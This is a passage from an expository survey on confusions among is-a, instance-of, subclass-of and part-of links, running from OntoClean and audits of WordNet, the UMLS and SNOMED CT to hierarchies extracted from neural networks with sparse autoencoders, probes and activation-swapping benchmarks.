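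Links from an individual to a class also vary. "Percy is a penguin" can be read as placing Percy in the set of penguins or as applying the predicate "penguin" to him. Either way, he inherits whatever holds of every penguin. A node for "the penguin that won the race" instead uses the class to describe an individual, and the description makes sense even if no penguin won. In "the emperor penguin is a species", the subject is the kind itself, treated as a single individual. Kaplan and Schubert (2001), in *Measuring and Improving the Quality of World Knowledge Extracted From WordNet*, give the example "gold is a noble metal", where "gold" names one element, a member of the set of noble metals. In "I have some gold in my hand", the same word refers to a quantity of the metal.

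Brachman's recommendation was to break is-a into its components and build representation languages out of those.

### False conclusions from mixed links

Suppose that Percy is an emperor penguin and that a program follows every is-a link in the same way. It can then reason as follows:

1. Percy is an emperor penguin.
2. The emperor penguin is a species.
3. Therefore Percy is a species.

Both premises are true. Each is an instance-of link, and instance-of is not transitive. Replace the second premise with "every emperor penguin is a bird", which is a subclass-of link, and the argument becomes valid. In set notation, where ∈ means "is a member of" and ⊆ means "is a subset of":

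Percy ∈ EmperorPenguin and EmperorPenguin ⊆ Bird, so Percy ∈ Bird

Percy ∈ EmperorPenguin and EmperorPenguin ∈ Species, from which nothing follows about Percy and Species

Properties can be wrongly inherited in the same way. In *WordNet Nouns* (2006), Miller and Hristea point out that "women are numerous" makes sense but "Rosa Parks is numerous" does not. Being numerous is a property of the class, so its members cannot inherit it. Nicola Guarino and Christopher Welty write in *Evaluating Ontological Decisions with Ontoclean* that most introductory courses teach the difference between a class such as Human and an instance such as Chris, but don't cover classes such as Species, whose members are themselves classes.

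Reading part-of as subclass-of produces a different error:

1. An engine is a car. (The builder drew an is-a link where part-of was correct.)
2. A car can seat people.
3. Therefore an engine can seat people.

Nobody would write "an engine is a car," but it is easier to make the same mistake in a diagram by drawing an is-a link from engine to car. Like subclass-of, part-of is transitive. A piston is part of an engine and an engine is part of a car, so a piston is part of a car. A diagram of a car's parts therefore has the same shape as a taxonomy of vehicles, and a test for transitivity can't distinguish them. The mistake causes errors when a program passes properties down the links, because the engine then inherits the properties of a car. Guarino and Welty suggest that beginners are misled by set theory, where a subset is a part of the larger set. But the parts of a set of cars are smaller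 sets of cars, while an engine is part of an individual car.

Builders who notice the problem often create a class called "car part" and put engine under that. This is still wrong, because someone can take an engine out of a car and put it in a boat, where it remains an engine but is no longer a car part.

### OntoClean

The engine in the boat is an example of a general test. OntoClean, a method Guarino and Welty introduced in 2000, finds bad is-a links by examining the classes at both ends. The builder labels each class using a few notions from philosophy, then checks whether the labels allow the link. Guarino and Welty explain these notions in *An Overview of OntoClean* roughly as follows.

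A class is rigid if its members cannot stop belonging to it without ceasing to exist. Person is usually rigid. Student is anti-rigid, because every student could stop being one. "Hard thing" falls in between, because a hammer has to be hard but a dry sponge can soften and still be a sponge.

An identity criterion determines whether two members of a class are the same thing. Durations of the same length are the same duration, so there is only one "one hour", but intervals of the same length are different if they occur at different times. Someone working on a real ontology proposed making time interval a subclass of time duration, since "all time intervals are time durations" sounds right. But then 1:00–2:00 next Tuesday and 2:00–3:00 next Wednesday would be two things as intervals and one thing as durations. The sentence really means that every interval *has* a duration.

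Unity concerns what makes something a whole. The Atlantic is a whole, and there is at least some way to tell which water belongs to it and which belongs to another ocean. An amount of water need not be a whole, since it would be the same amount even if it were scattered. Guarino and Welty say that the class of amounts of water has anti-unity.

The last notion, dependence, is about whether a thing can belong to the class without some other thing existing. Nobody can be a student without something to study or somewhere to study it, but a caterpillar doesn't need anything else to exist to be a caterpillar. Guarino and Welty find dependence hard to formalize and mostly leave it to intuition. Dependence is mainly used to separate roles, such as student, from phases, such as caterpillar, which rigidity can't distinguish because both are anti-rigid.

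Four rules then restrict which class can be the parent of which:

1. If the parent is anti-rigid, the child must be anti-rigid.
2. If the parent has an identity criterion, the child must have the same one.
3. If the parent has a unity criterion, the child must have the same one.
4. If the parent has anti-unity, the child must have it too.

The first rule forbids putting person under student. That link would mean that every person is necessarily a student. If Ann is a person, she would then be a student. Because student is anti-rigid, there is a possible situation in which she exists but is not a student. Because person is rigid, she is still a person in that situation, which contradicts the link. The rule allows the opposite link, student under person.

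The word "necessarily" is essential to this proof. In *Towards a Consistent Logical Framework for Ontological Analysis*, Aaron Kaplan objected that an anti-rigid class can sit above a rigid one if the link means only that every member of the rigid class is in fact a member of the anti-rigid one. If everyone alive enrolled in a course tomorrow, every person would be a student. Guarino and Welty's overview avoids the objection by defining the parent-child relation over every possible state of affairs. This definition limits the rule's use for anyone who has only observed cases, such as a table of which things have occurred together, because observing a pattern does not show that it is necessary.

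Guarino and Welty demonstrate the method on a taxonomy with about two dozen classes, most of whose links come from real ontologies, including WordNet and a 1993 version of Cyc, a large hand-built store of common-sense knowledge. These are some of the links they examine:

| Child under parent | Labels | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living being under amount of matter | The parent has anti-unity; the child's members are wholes | Breaks rule 4 | A living being consists of matter |
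| Social entity under group of people | The same conflict | Breaks rule 4 | A club consists of people |
| Animal under agent | The parent is anti-rigid; the child is rigid | Breaks rule 1 | Every agent is an animal or a social entity |
| Apple under food | The same conflict | Breaks rule 1 | Remove the link; it probably expressed a purpose |
| Vertebrate under animal | Both are rigid and have the same unity criterion | Passes | None |

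The social entity case also fails because clubs and groups of people have different identity conditions. A bridge club and a poker club may have exactly the same members, making them two clubs but one group of people. If one member leaves, the same club continues with a different group of people. In the animal and agent case, the builder meant that animals *can* be agents but used a link that means all animals are agents, a common mistake among programmers.

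Some repairs require new classes. Caterpillar and butterfly are both anti-rigid, so the animal that persists as one turns into the other needs a class of its own. The original taxonomy had none, so Guarino and Welty add lepidopteran. Country needs to be split into two classes, region and state, because Prussia still exists as a region but not as a state.

The results depend on the labels, which different builders could choose differently. If "food" means anything that people are able to digest, an apple may well be food for as long as it exists, and then the link from apple to food breaks no rule about rigidity. Guarino and Welty accept this. They present OntoClean as a way to work out the consequences of a builder's choices, so a violation shows that a label or the link is wrong, but not which one. One of their own repairs is hard to accept. They remove the link from animal to physical object,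 although it breaks none of the four rules, because they hold that an animal stops existing when it dies while its body remains. Many people would rather say that a dead penguin is still a penguin and keep the link.

Far fewer classes have several parents in the cleaned taxonomy than in the original. Many of the extra parent links represented composition, purpose or possibility, all of which English can express with "is a".

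### Audits of WordNet

These distinctions matter more because even careful builders often get them wrong. WordNet is a useful test case, and it bears directly on neural hierarchies because Park and colleagues took their parent and child concepts from it. Its creators meant it as a dictionary and thesaurus for people. They linked a word *x* to a more general word *y* if English speakers accept the sentence "an *x* is a (kind of) *y*", which allows most of the readings in Brachman's catalogue.

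Kaplan and Schubert drew 200 links at random and checked whether everything in each link's lower class belongs to its upper class. One of them judged that 130 of the links (65%) clearly joined two classes in this way, and that another 37 linked an individual to a class. The remaining 35% are not all errors, because they include links where the annotator could not tell which class a node stood for, as happened with 54 of the 400 nodes.

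WordNet places gold dust under gold, gold under noble metal, and noble metal under metallic element. Each link sounds right by itself, but together they imply that gold dust is an element. The error comes from the ambiguous node "gold", which the first link treats as a substance that comes in quantities and the second treats as one particular element.

A second sample of 100 links favoured common words and the upper levels of the hierarchy, which a working program would use more. Both researchers judged it separately and accepted similar numbers of links, 74 and 77, but they often disagreed about which links were bad. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.38. With those totals, this implies that one rejected 26 links and the other 23, but only about 13 were the same. Kaplan and Schubert had already written detailed instructions to make the judgments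 more consistent. They concluded that many of WordNet's nodes, particularly abstract ones near the top, do not have a precise enough meaning for the question to have an answer. Links from individuals to classes made up at most 3% of this sample, because names of individuals are at the bottom of the hierarchy and are mostly rare words.

Philippe Martin got much lower numbers with a different method. His *Some Semantic Corrections and Additions to WordNet 1.7* lists 335 corrections to the noun hierarchy. He removed 120 links, changed the kind of 146 and changed the destination of 72 (the subtotals add up to 338). Martin attached WordNet's nouns to an ontology that states which categories exclude each other, for example that nothing is both a person and a machine. A program could then flag any concept that fell under two exclusive categories. About 240 of the links he deleted or changed were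 inconsistent with others in this way. Among the links whose kind he changed were these:

- WordNet had turtledove under the genus *Streptopelia*. A dove is not a taxonomic group, so Martin made it a member of the genus.
- It had tangerine under tangerine tree, which he changed to part-of.
- It had the city of Dunkirk under amphibious operation, because of the evacuation in 1940. He made the city the location of one.

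Martin's total is consistent with Kaplan and Schubert's 35%. His count excludes the links he converted to instance-of, which were the largest group of problems in their random sample. His program also detected a wrong link only if it contradicted a stated exclusion or duplicated another link, so other wrong links stayed in. Some of his corrections were choices between two defensible options. For example, he calls his decision to stop classing life expectancy as a kind of lifetime "quite arbitrary".

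WordNet's editors separated individuals from classes after ontologists asked them to. They resisted at first because they had not designed WordNet as an ontology. Miller and Hristea found no shortcut for identifying individuals, since many capitalized nouns do not name them. They went through 24,073 sets of synonyms by hand and tagged 7,671, a little under a third, as instances. WordNet 2.1 marks these with a separate symbol, so programs can skip them.

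Even the distinction between instances and classes required judgment. Beethoven the composer is an instance, but in "she loved to listen to Beethoven" the name covers a class of works. Hristea counted the Bible as an instance, like other sacred texts, but Miller counted it as a class because WordNet lists the King James and other versions under it. They settled on class and admitted that the Bible may have become a special case only because WordNet's compilers knew more about it than about other scriptures. They also required every instance to be a proper noun. This rule lets Berlin and Rosa Parks count as instances, but it leaves "gold is a noble metal" as a link between two classes, and it would not block the argument that Percy is a species.

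### Circular and default links in medicine

Medical terminologies have the same faults on a larger scale. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine maintains, merges more than fifty vocabularies and had about 800,000 concepts in 2001. Its editors keep the hierarchical links of every source, whatever they mean, and some sources mix is-a with part-of or "manifestation of". Bodenreider, in *Circular Hierarchical Relationships in the UMLS* (2001), reports that only about a quarter of the hierarchical links had a stated type, and warns against assuming that the rest are is-a links.

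Bodenreider looked for circles, in which a concept is its own ancestor. A sound hierarchy has none. He found about 13,000 concepts linked to themselves, 1,800 pairs of concepts in which each was the parent of the other, and about 120 longer circles. Many arose when the editors merged synonyms. For example, one vocabulary puts "fever of unknown origin" under "fever", and another puts "fever, unspecified" under "fever of unknown origin". The UMLS treats "fever" and "fever, unspecified" as one concept, so that concept becomes both parent and child of "fever of unknown origin".

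Other circles arise from differences in meaning between the sources. "Nausea and vomiting" can mean having both symptoms, which makes it a special case of nausea, or having either one, which makes nausea a special case of it. Some vocabularies put salts under their acids and others put the acids under the salts, although neither is a kind of the other. About 15,000 of the several million links in the UMLS are faulty, but a circle affects every concept below it, and Bodenreider found the number of concepts with a circle somewhere among their ancestors "astonishingly large". Circles also prevent the routine removal of shortcut links, a clean-up that Grandien and colleagues applied to their graphs of neural features.

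Checking for circles would not catch the next error, which Burgun and Bodenreider found in the same system:

1. Tuberculous Addison's disease is an Addison's disease.
2. Addison's disease is an autoimmune disease.
3. Therefore tuberculous Addison's disease is an autoimmune disease.

The conclusion is false, because in these patients tuberculosis caused the disease. The second premise holds for many but not all cases of Addison's disease. Burgun and Bodenreider read the link as "is generally a", which is close to Brachman's set and prototype. A similar confusion affects hip dislocation. Most dislocated hips result from injury, so the UMLS treated "hip dislocation" and "acquired hip dislocation" as synonyms. This made congenital hip dislocation, which a child is born with, a kind of acquired hip dislocation.

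### Parts as subclasses in SNOMED CT

The builders of SNOMED CT, a terminology for electronic health records, deliberately used is-a for parts. Doctors count an injury to a finger as an injury to the hand, and they expect a search for hand injuries to find it. The software behind SNOMED CT was good at following is-a links but could not chain part-of links. *Replacing SEP-Triplets in SNOMED CT using Tractable Description Logic Operators* (Spackman and colleagues, 2007) describes how the terminology used the transitivity of is-a to simulate that of part-of.

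The method gives each body part three nodes. For the hand, they are the entire hand, the proper parts of the hand, and "hand structure", which covers both of the others. The builders then place "finger structure" under the parts of the hand. Every step from the finger upwards is now an is-a link:

entire finger → finger structure → part of hand → hand structure

None of these links is false as it stands, since a finger does belong to the class "the hand or any part of it". If the definition of a hand injury is "an injury to a hand structure", the software correctly files a finger injury under it. But the same reasoning goes wrong for some procedures:

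1. Amputation of a finger is an amputation of a finger structure.
2. Every finger structure is a hand structure.
3. Amputation of the hand is any amputation of a hand structure.
4. Therefore amputation of a finger is a kind of amputation of the hand.

A search for patients who had lost a hand would also return patients who had lost a finger. The mistake is in the third line, which should refer to the entire hand. Amputations need that node but injuries need the other one, so for every procedure and disease in the terminology, whoever writes the definition has to choose the node that gives the intended inference.

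Practice was not that consistent. SNOMED International's *Anatomical Concept Model* acknowledges that editors deliberately put some things that are not part of an organ under that organ's structure node. Perirenal tissue, which surrounds the kidney, is a "kidney structure" so that an abscess there counts as a renal abscess. Because of such exceptions, readers cannot safely assume that "kidney structure" means "the kidney or a part of it". The document notes "undesirable variation and arbitrariness".

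The alternative is to make part-of a separate relation. SNOMED International's *Additional Logic Features* explains that if part-of is declared transitive, software can infer that an entire finger is part of an entire upper limb without any is-a link between them. A second rule can then carry locations from part to whole, so that an injury located in the finger is also located in the hand. Amputations use a different relation, "exact location", to which that rule does not apply. The software therefore still classifies finger injuries as hand injuries, but it no longer infers that a patient who lost a finger lost a hand.

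## Whether links in neural hierarchies mix up relations

SNOMED CT's editors knew that some of their is-a links stood for part-of, and they documented the convention. In a hierarchy extracted from a neural network, links can stand for several relations without anyone intending it. A researcher may define a link so broadly that many relations fit. An extraction method may link two features only because they fire on the same inputs. The network may also represent kinds of car and parts of a car in the same way, in which case even a perfect method could not distinguish them.

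### Broad definitions

Grandien and colleagues cite Brachman's article on is-a when they define their links, but their definition is looser than Brachman's advice allows. It requires a parent to be more general than its child, and the child's presence in an image should usually imply the parent's. "Tennis" goes under "sport", which is an ordinary is-a link, but "tennis racket" goes under "tennis" because a racket is a specific aspect of tennis. Treating both as is-a links leads to the false conclusion that a tennis racket is a sport.

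The definition makes better sense as a claim about pictures. A picture of a tennis racket usually has something to do with tennis, and therefore with sport. On this reading all the links express one relation, which would help someone searching a collection of images. But that relation doesn't support the inferences of a taxonomy. A program that passed properties down the link from sport to racket would wrongly assign rules to rackets.

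Sakata and colleagues (2026), who looked for hierarchies in language models, also use one label for different relations. They count both Cairo under Egypt and Messi under soccer player as parent-child pairs, although Cairo is linked to Egypt by part-of and Messi to soccer player by instance-of. They fit a separate map for each domain, so places and professions don't have to share one, but an average over the domains would not show how well the method handles either relation.

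Researchers often check such pairs against hand-built resources like WordNet, whose links mix several relations. A network that kept these relations apart would therefore score worse than a method that reproduced WordNet perfectly, including the mixture.

### Eggs, angels and billiards

The hierarchies that Grandien and colleagues extracted contain a wider range of relations than their definition does. These examples come from a Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity limits, trained on image embeddings from CLIP:

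| Child under parent | What connects them | What would follow from an is-a link |
|---|---|---|
| Rooster under chicken | A rooster is a kind of chicken | Roosters have feathers, which is true |
| Egg under chicken | Hens lay eggs | Eggs have feathers |
| Angel under bird | Probably wings and feathers | Angels hatch from eggs |
| Billiards under pool, beside swimming pools | The word "pool" | Billiards belongs to the same kind of thing as swimming pools |

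Grandien and colleagues find it sensible to group roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. They also remark that a model may assign higher confidence to a picture showing an egg than to a chicken having laid it. This is a good reason not to read the link as is-a, because if every rooster is a chicken, nobody can reasonably be more confident that something is a rooster than that it is a chicken.

The angels may result from a bad label. If the feature called "birds" really responds to feathered wings, angels belong under it and only the name is wrong. Grandien and colleagues, however, trace the billiards grouping to CLIP itself. CLIP learned from pictures with captions, and captions for both swimming pools and billiard tables contain "pool", so the network places them close together. The SAE then recovers a grouping that CLIP really has, but that grouping is based on a word with two meanings.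 Grandien and colleagues also trained SAEs on DINOv2, an image model trained without text, so one could check this explanation by looking for the same grouping there.

### Links between unrelated features

*Tree SAE* documents a worse failure in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. One feature fires mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". The co-activation rule gave this feature three children. Two respond to more specific expressions of time, but the third responds to "Republican" and "Democrat".

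The political feature has a perfect score because the time feature is active wherever the political feature is. The time feature is only weakly active there, but the rule counts any activation above zero. A stricter cut-off on the score would therefore not remove the link. Requiring a minimum activation for the parent might remove it, but could also remove good links, since a genuine parent can fire weakly when its child already represents part of the parent's concept.

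A second failure involves dense features, which fire on a large share of all tokens. One that the researchers couldn't interpret was active on 20% of the test tokens, and its direction is close to the one along which the activations vary most. The rule made it a parent of most of the interpretable, less frequent features because they had perfect scores with it. Frequency alone can't explain these scores, since a feature that fired on a random 20% of tokens would be active on only about 20% of another feature's inputs. This one must fire systematically where the interpretable features do.

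The proposed remedy is a second test, the reconstruction condition, which uses the directions of the two features. The researcher first trains a probe to recognise the tokens on which the child fires. The probe's direction, *d\**, serves as the true direction of the child's concept. With all directions scaled to length 1, the score is

S(parent, child) = min(*d\** · *d*(child), *d\** · *d*(parent))

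A high score requires both features to point partly towards the child's concept. Suppose the time feature, the parent, points along (1, 0, 0), the true direction for "Monday" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the Monday feature, the child, adds the refinement (0, 1, 0). The dot products are 0.8 for the child and 0.6 for the parent, so the score is 0.6. Suppose instead that the child is a political feature with direction (0, 0, 1), and the true direction for party names is (0.1, 0, 0.995). The child's dot product is 0.995, but the time feature's is only 0.1, so the link fails.

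The reconstruction condition isn't enough by itself either. A feature that fires on the tokens "Mon" and "Poly", and apparently represents numerical prefixes, was better aligned in direction with the Monday feature than the time feature was. Co-activation rules it out as a parent, because a general concept has to be active across the child's inputs. The reconstruction condition rules out the political child.

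### How a Tree SAE learns its links

A Tree SAE applies both ideas during training. Its features sit on two or four levels, and each feature below the top level has either one parent on a higher level or no parent. A feature with a parent can fire only when the parent does. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors at successive levels.

A small calculation shows how this favours related parents. Suppose a token's activations are a vector *r* of length 1, and a child feature can reproduce *r* exactly but can fire only when its parent does. If the parent stays off, both levels reconstruct nothing and the total error is 1 + 1 = 2. If the parent fires and its direction accounts for 0.6 of *r*, as in the Monday example, the first level leaves an error of 0.64. The child can then reduce the second level's error to 0, so the total is 0.64.

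If the parent's direction is at right angles to *r*, the parent can still fire with a strength of 0.1. The first level's error is then 1.01, but the child can now fire, which reduces the second level's error to 0.01 and the total to 1.02. This total is worse than with a related parent but much better than if the parent did not fire. (The calculation ignores the limit on the number of active features.) An unrelated parent that fires just enough to let its child fire can therefore persist through training. This may explain the link from time to party names in a Tree SAE.

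*Tree SAE* includes a proof, for one parent and one child, that training leads either to a high reconstruction score or to the parent learning the child's concept. The second outcome leaves no hierarchy, and a real parent has many children and can't match all their directions. Training also moves child features that have not fired for ten million tokens to new parents, giving priority to parents with a large accumulated reconstruction error per existing child. This reduces the number of unused features, but the choice of parent doesn't take meaning into account.

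The main experiments used about 24,000 features at layer 5 of GPT-2 small. For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 parents and counted a link as hierarchical if both parent and child were among the five features best aligned with the child's probe. More links passed this test in Tree SAEs than in ordinary, Matryoshka or matching-pursuit SAEs. The links built into the tree did slightly better than links recovered from the same SAE by a binary form of masked cosine similarity. Tree SAEs also reconstructed the activations better than ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs. However, they had more unused features, and some of their links still failed the test.

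The comparison favours Tree SAEs because their training encourages the property it measures. It also doesn't test for any particular relation. The representation of a racket probably has something in common with that of tennis, and an engine's with that of a car, so both pairs could easily fire together and pass the reconstruction condition. The condition can remove unrelated pairs, such as Republicans placed under time, but it can't distinguish kinds of car from parts of a car.

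### Automatic labels for links

Another approach is to accept that the links represent different relations and label each one. Winnicki and colleagues do this for their co-occurrence graph of a biology textbook and for a second graph. The second graph connects features at layer 20 of a Gemma model to features at layer 21, using a transcoder, a sparse network that models how one layer's activations produce another's. For a given sentence, a link means that both features and the pathway between them are active.

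For the co-occurrence graph, the labelling step compares sentences in which both features are active with contrasting ones. For the layer-to-layer graph, it uses the strongest supporting sentences and information about the pathway. The label should describe the connection that the evidence shows, not just repeat the features' names. This follows Woods's old advice to state what each link means, and it could separate "part of" from "kind of" wherever the textbook does.

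However, the labels describe the textbook at least as much as the model. If the sentences behind a link explain that mitochondria are parts of cells, "part of" is the right label whatever the network does with the two features. The labeller might also already know the relation and supply it despite poor evidence. In the layer-to-layer graph, a pathway is evidence that one feature influences another, but a label such as "part of" is an interpretation of that influence. A heart feature might contribute to a circulation feature because hearts pump blood, because the words often occur together, or for some other reason.

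### Probing for relations between words

A network may distinguish two relations even if an extraction method confuses them. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the vectors for two nouns reveal how the nouns are related. The researchers used sentences whose words people had already matched to WordNet senses, and recorded each noun's vector at a model's last layer. A probe then classified the second noun as more general than the first, more specific, its whole, its part, its synonym, its opposite or unrelated.

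For each answer, the probe learns a matrix *W* and computes a score from the two nouns' vectors:

score = *a*ᵀ*Wb*

The matrix lets the score depend on the order of the nouns. For example, if robin is (1, 0), bird is (0, 1), and the matrix has a 1 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere, then robin followed by bird scores 1, while bird followed by robin scores 0.

No noun in the test set had appeared in training in any form, and the two nouns always came from different sentences. Cao and colleagues measured success with F1, which combines the share of the probe's predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. They subtracted the F1 of a probe trained on random vectors to remove any success that came from learning how common each relation was.

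The strongest model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.25 and 0.22 for the two directions of the general-specific relation and 0.27 and 0.21 for the two directions of part-whole. Its score for unrelated pairs was 0.46. The vectors therefore indicated whether two nouns were related more reliably than how they were related. The probe also did poorly on direction. Cao and colleagues counted how often it classified a pair correctly and then gave the reverse relation when they swapped the nouns. After the same subtraction, this score was at most 0.18 for general-specific pairs and 0.07 for part-whole pairs.

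The low scores are compatible with a network that mixes up relations, but they don't show that it does. The published results give the success rate for each relation but not which wrong answers the probe gave, so it may have mistaken parts for kinds or mistaken both for unrelated nouns. The nouns also appeared in separate sentences, so the model didn't need to relate them. The model might compute the relation only when a question requires it, or store it in a form that this kind of probe can't detect. The correct answers came from WordNet, and the test excluded named individuals, so it provides little evidence about instance-of.

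### No general direction for part-of

Proietti and Lenci (2025) concentrated on the part-of relation in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*. They tested GPT-4 and two 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. All three models are old, and newer ones may well do better.

A wheel is part of a car, but a car is not part of a wheel. Proietti and Lenci therefore tested each pair in both directions and gave credit only if both answers were right. On pairs from ConceptNet, a large collection of common-sense relations, GPT-4 passed for 69% when the pairs were phrased as questions and 66% when they were phrased as true-or-false statements. In a manual check of about 4,000 parts that GPT-4 listed itself, 97.5% were correct. Yet it passed the two-way test for only 81% of its own parts as questions and 75% as statements. Listing parts is apparently easier for GPT-4 than applying the part-whole relation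 consistently.

The two Llama models also assigned a higher probability to the correct order, such as "the wheel is a part of the car", in only about three quarters of cases. These errors don't show that the models confuse parts with kinds, because a model could correctly identify the relation as part-of and still get its direction wrong.

One case came closer to confusion between relations. When Proietti and Lenci asked for the parts of a temple, the models sometimes named instances of temples, such as Hagia Sophia. Such answers were rare, and the wording of the question may have contributed to them, since people can also say in English that dogs are "part of" the mammals.

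They then looked for part-of in the tables of vectors that Llama 2 uses to read and write tokens. They subtracted the whole's vector from the part's in each pair, then averaged the differences to get a part-of direction. If part-of had its own direction, most pairs should point along it. Over a quarter of the pairs from ConceptNet and other human sources pointed the other way, and only 10% to 14% aligned with it better than the best random pair did.

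Separate directions for birds, mammals, buildings and vehicles worked much better. Bird pairs had an average dot product of 44 with the bird direction but −2 with the vehicle direction. Proietti and Lenci infer that the models encode parts of birds and parts of vehicles separately, without a general notion of part.

Even that may be too generous. Suppose the vector for every bird is roughly *b*, and the vectors for the parts have nothing in common. Each pair's difference is then a part's vector minus *b*, and these differences average to about −*b*. Every bird pair aligns with this direction, because −*b* · −*b* is positive, but so would a false pair such as carburettor and penguin. This objection applies especially to the vehicle data, whose 51 pairs come from only seven vehicles. Comparing real parts of birds with words that aren't parts of birds, while keeping the birds the same, could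 rule it out. As it stands, the experiment is good evidence against a simple general direction for part-of in these tables, and weaker evidence for separate directions by category.

### Swapping classes inside a model

All of these tests use a network's vectors or its answers. The MIOE benchmark instead measures which answers change when the network's activations are changed. Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, built it with data from Wikidata, WordNet and schema.org. The instance-of half has 1,099 individuals or other entities in 54 classes, and the subclass-of half has 1,113 concepts in 39 classes.

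Each test uses a base subject and a source subject. Suppose the base is Amsterdam, a city, and the source is Australia, a country. The researchers run the model on both and copy part of Australia's activations into Amsterdam's. Two things should then happen:

1. Given "Amsterdam is an instance of", the model should now answer "country". The share of successes is the Cause score.
2. Given "Amsterdam belongs to the country of", it should still answer "Netherlands". The share of successes is the Iso score.

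The difficulty lies in deciding which part to copy. In an ideal case, Amsterdam's activations might be (2, 5) and Australia's (7, 1), with the first number representing the class and the second the location. Copying only the first gives (7, 5), which changes the class and preserves the location. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the class may be spread across all of them. The most successful methods therefore learn a subspace, a set of directions *W*, and compute

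new activations = base + *W*ᵀ*W*(source − base)

This replaces only what lies within the subspace. Training adjusts *W* until the swaps change the class. A multi-task version also trains *W* to preserve the other answers.

The models were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have 36 layers each. The benchmark uses only prompts that a model answers correctly before any swap. These are the best single-layer results for the 8B model on subjects that were not in the training data, with the average of Cause and Iso as the combined score:

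| Method | Instance-of: Cause | Iso | Combined | Subclass-of: Cause | Iso | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.472 | 0.352 | 0.412 | 0.584 | 0.210 | 0.397 |
| Selected activation values | 0.441 | 0.409 | 0.425 | 0.528 | 0.334 | 0.431 |
| Selected values, multi-task | 0.418 | 0.469 | 0.443 | 0.491 | 0.389 | 0.440 |
| Learned subspace | 0.589 | 0.579 | 0.584 | 0.509 | 0.483 | 0.496 |
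| Learned subspace, multi-task | 0.527 | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.496 | 0.530 | 0.513 |

The last method reached 0.587 for instance-of and 0.542 for subclass-of with familiar subjects and new wordings. The methods ranked in the same order on the 4B model, where the best results were 0.556 for instance-of and 0.566 for subclass-of.

A swap that changed nothing would get a combined score of about 0.5. By the benchmark's definitions, it would get 1 for Iso, because the model was already right, and about 0 for Cause. So 0.542 is only slightly better than doing nothing, and the SAE's scores are lower than that. The separate scores are more informative. The best instance-of method changed the class about half the time and left the other answer intact about two thirds of the time, which is evidence that the model uses something in that subspace to name the class.

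The SAE results also need caution. Zhang and colleagues trained their own SAEs on activations from the task, with at most 16,384 features, rather than using a large public one. Their method replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which loses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, so other answers can change even if the selected features are the right ones. An overseer relying on SAE features would face this reconstruction problem too.

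Swapping subspaces at four consecutive layers improved the best combined score to 0.667 for instance-of and 0.565 for subclass-of, so the relevant information is probably spread over several middle and later layers. Swaps worked better for airports and currencies, which have distinctive and regular attributes, than for broad classes such as food and material. The direction of a swap could also matter a great deal. In the 4B model, giving bodies of water the class of a food scored 0.711, while the reverse scored 0.042.

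### What counts as mixing

A low Iso score could mean that the network has mixed the class with unrelated facts, but it could also be a sign of inheritance. If a model infers some of a thing's properties from its class, changing the class should change those properties, and the benchmark would count the change as a failure. For example, if a model really classified Amsterdam as a country, its answer that Amsterdam belongs to the Netherlands should arguably change too. The problem is worse in the subclass-of half, where a successful swap must move a bird out of the class of birds without changing its "parent taxon", the next group up in biological classification.

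The benchmark's labels also mix up the two relations. Algorithm, disease, protein and software appear as parents in both halves, so some diseases count as instances of disease and others as subclasses. The 20 "instances" of animal have a taxonomic rank and a gestation period, which suggests that they are species rather than individual animals. A model trained on text that treats species as both instances and subclasses might reasonably use one mechanism for both relations.

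MIOE doesn't test whether links in neural hierarchies mix up instance-of and subclass-of relations. Zhang and colleagues learn one subspace from instance-of swaps and another from subclass-of swaps, and use each only for its own relation. The direct test would be to apply the instance-of subspace to a subclass-of question. Suppose the base is penguin and the source is truck. If the instance-of subspace changes the penguin's class to vehicle about as often as the subclass-of subspace does, the two relations share a mechanism.

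That test would need a control with random subspaces of the same size. The best subspaces for the 8B model have 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions, and a random subspace that large contains, on average, half the squared length of any vector. Two subspaces could therefore overlap substantially without sharing anything specific to the relations. The part-of relation would also need its own set of swaps, because it appears in MIOE only among the answers that should stay fixed, such as the parts of a machine, and the published scores average those with the rest.

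Using the same machinery for both relations would not necessarily be a mistake. "Percy is a bird" and "a penguin is a bird" both place something under bird, and both allow it to inherit whatever holds of every bird. Mixing the relations is harmful when it leads to the conclusion that Percy is a species. MIOE could be used to test for this, because one of its classes is "type of sport". Tennis is an instance of that class, but a particular tennis match is not. An experimenter could give a match the activations that make the model call something tennis, then check whether the model also starts to call the match a type of sport.

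## Defaults, exceptions and conflicting paths in symbolic networks

Separating is-a links into instance-of, subclass-of and part-of links stops a program from concluding that Percy the penguin is a species, but it can still conclude that he flies. The links from Percy to penguin and from penguin to bird are both correct, but the "flies" property stored at the bird node is only a default.

### Why "birds fly" fails as a strict rule

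In classical logic, the relevant part of the network looks like this:

1. Every bird flies: ∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x))
2. Every penguin is a bird: ∀x (Penguin(x) → Bird(x))
3. No penguin flies: ∀x (Penguin(x) → ¬Flies(x))
4. Percy is a penguin: Penguin(Percy)

Lines 1, 2 and 4 imply that Percy flies, and lines 3 and 4 imply that he doesn't. Any statement follows from a contradiction. If Percy flies, then "Percy flies or the moon is made of cheese" is true, and since Percy doesn't fly, the moon must be made of cheese. Leaving out line 4 removes the contradiction, but the other three lines imply that there are no penguins.

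People who find a contradiction in their beliefs usually give up one of those beliefs. Shapiro (2005) points out in *Notes on Inheritance Networks* that builders of networks with exceptions instead keep all the premises and ignore one of the conclusions. They then need a principle for choosing which conclusion to ignore.

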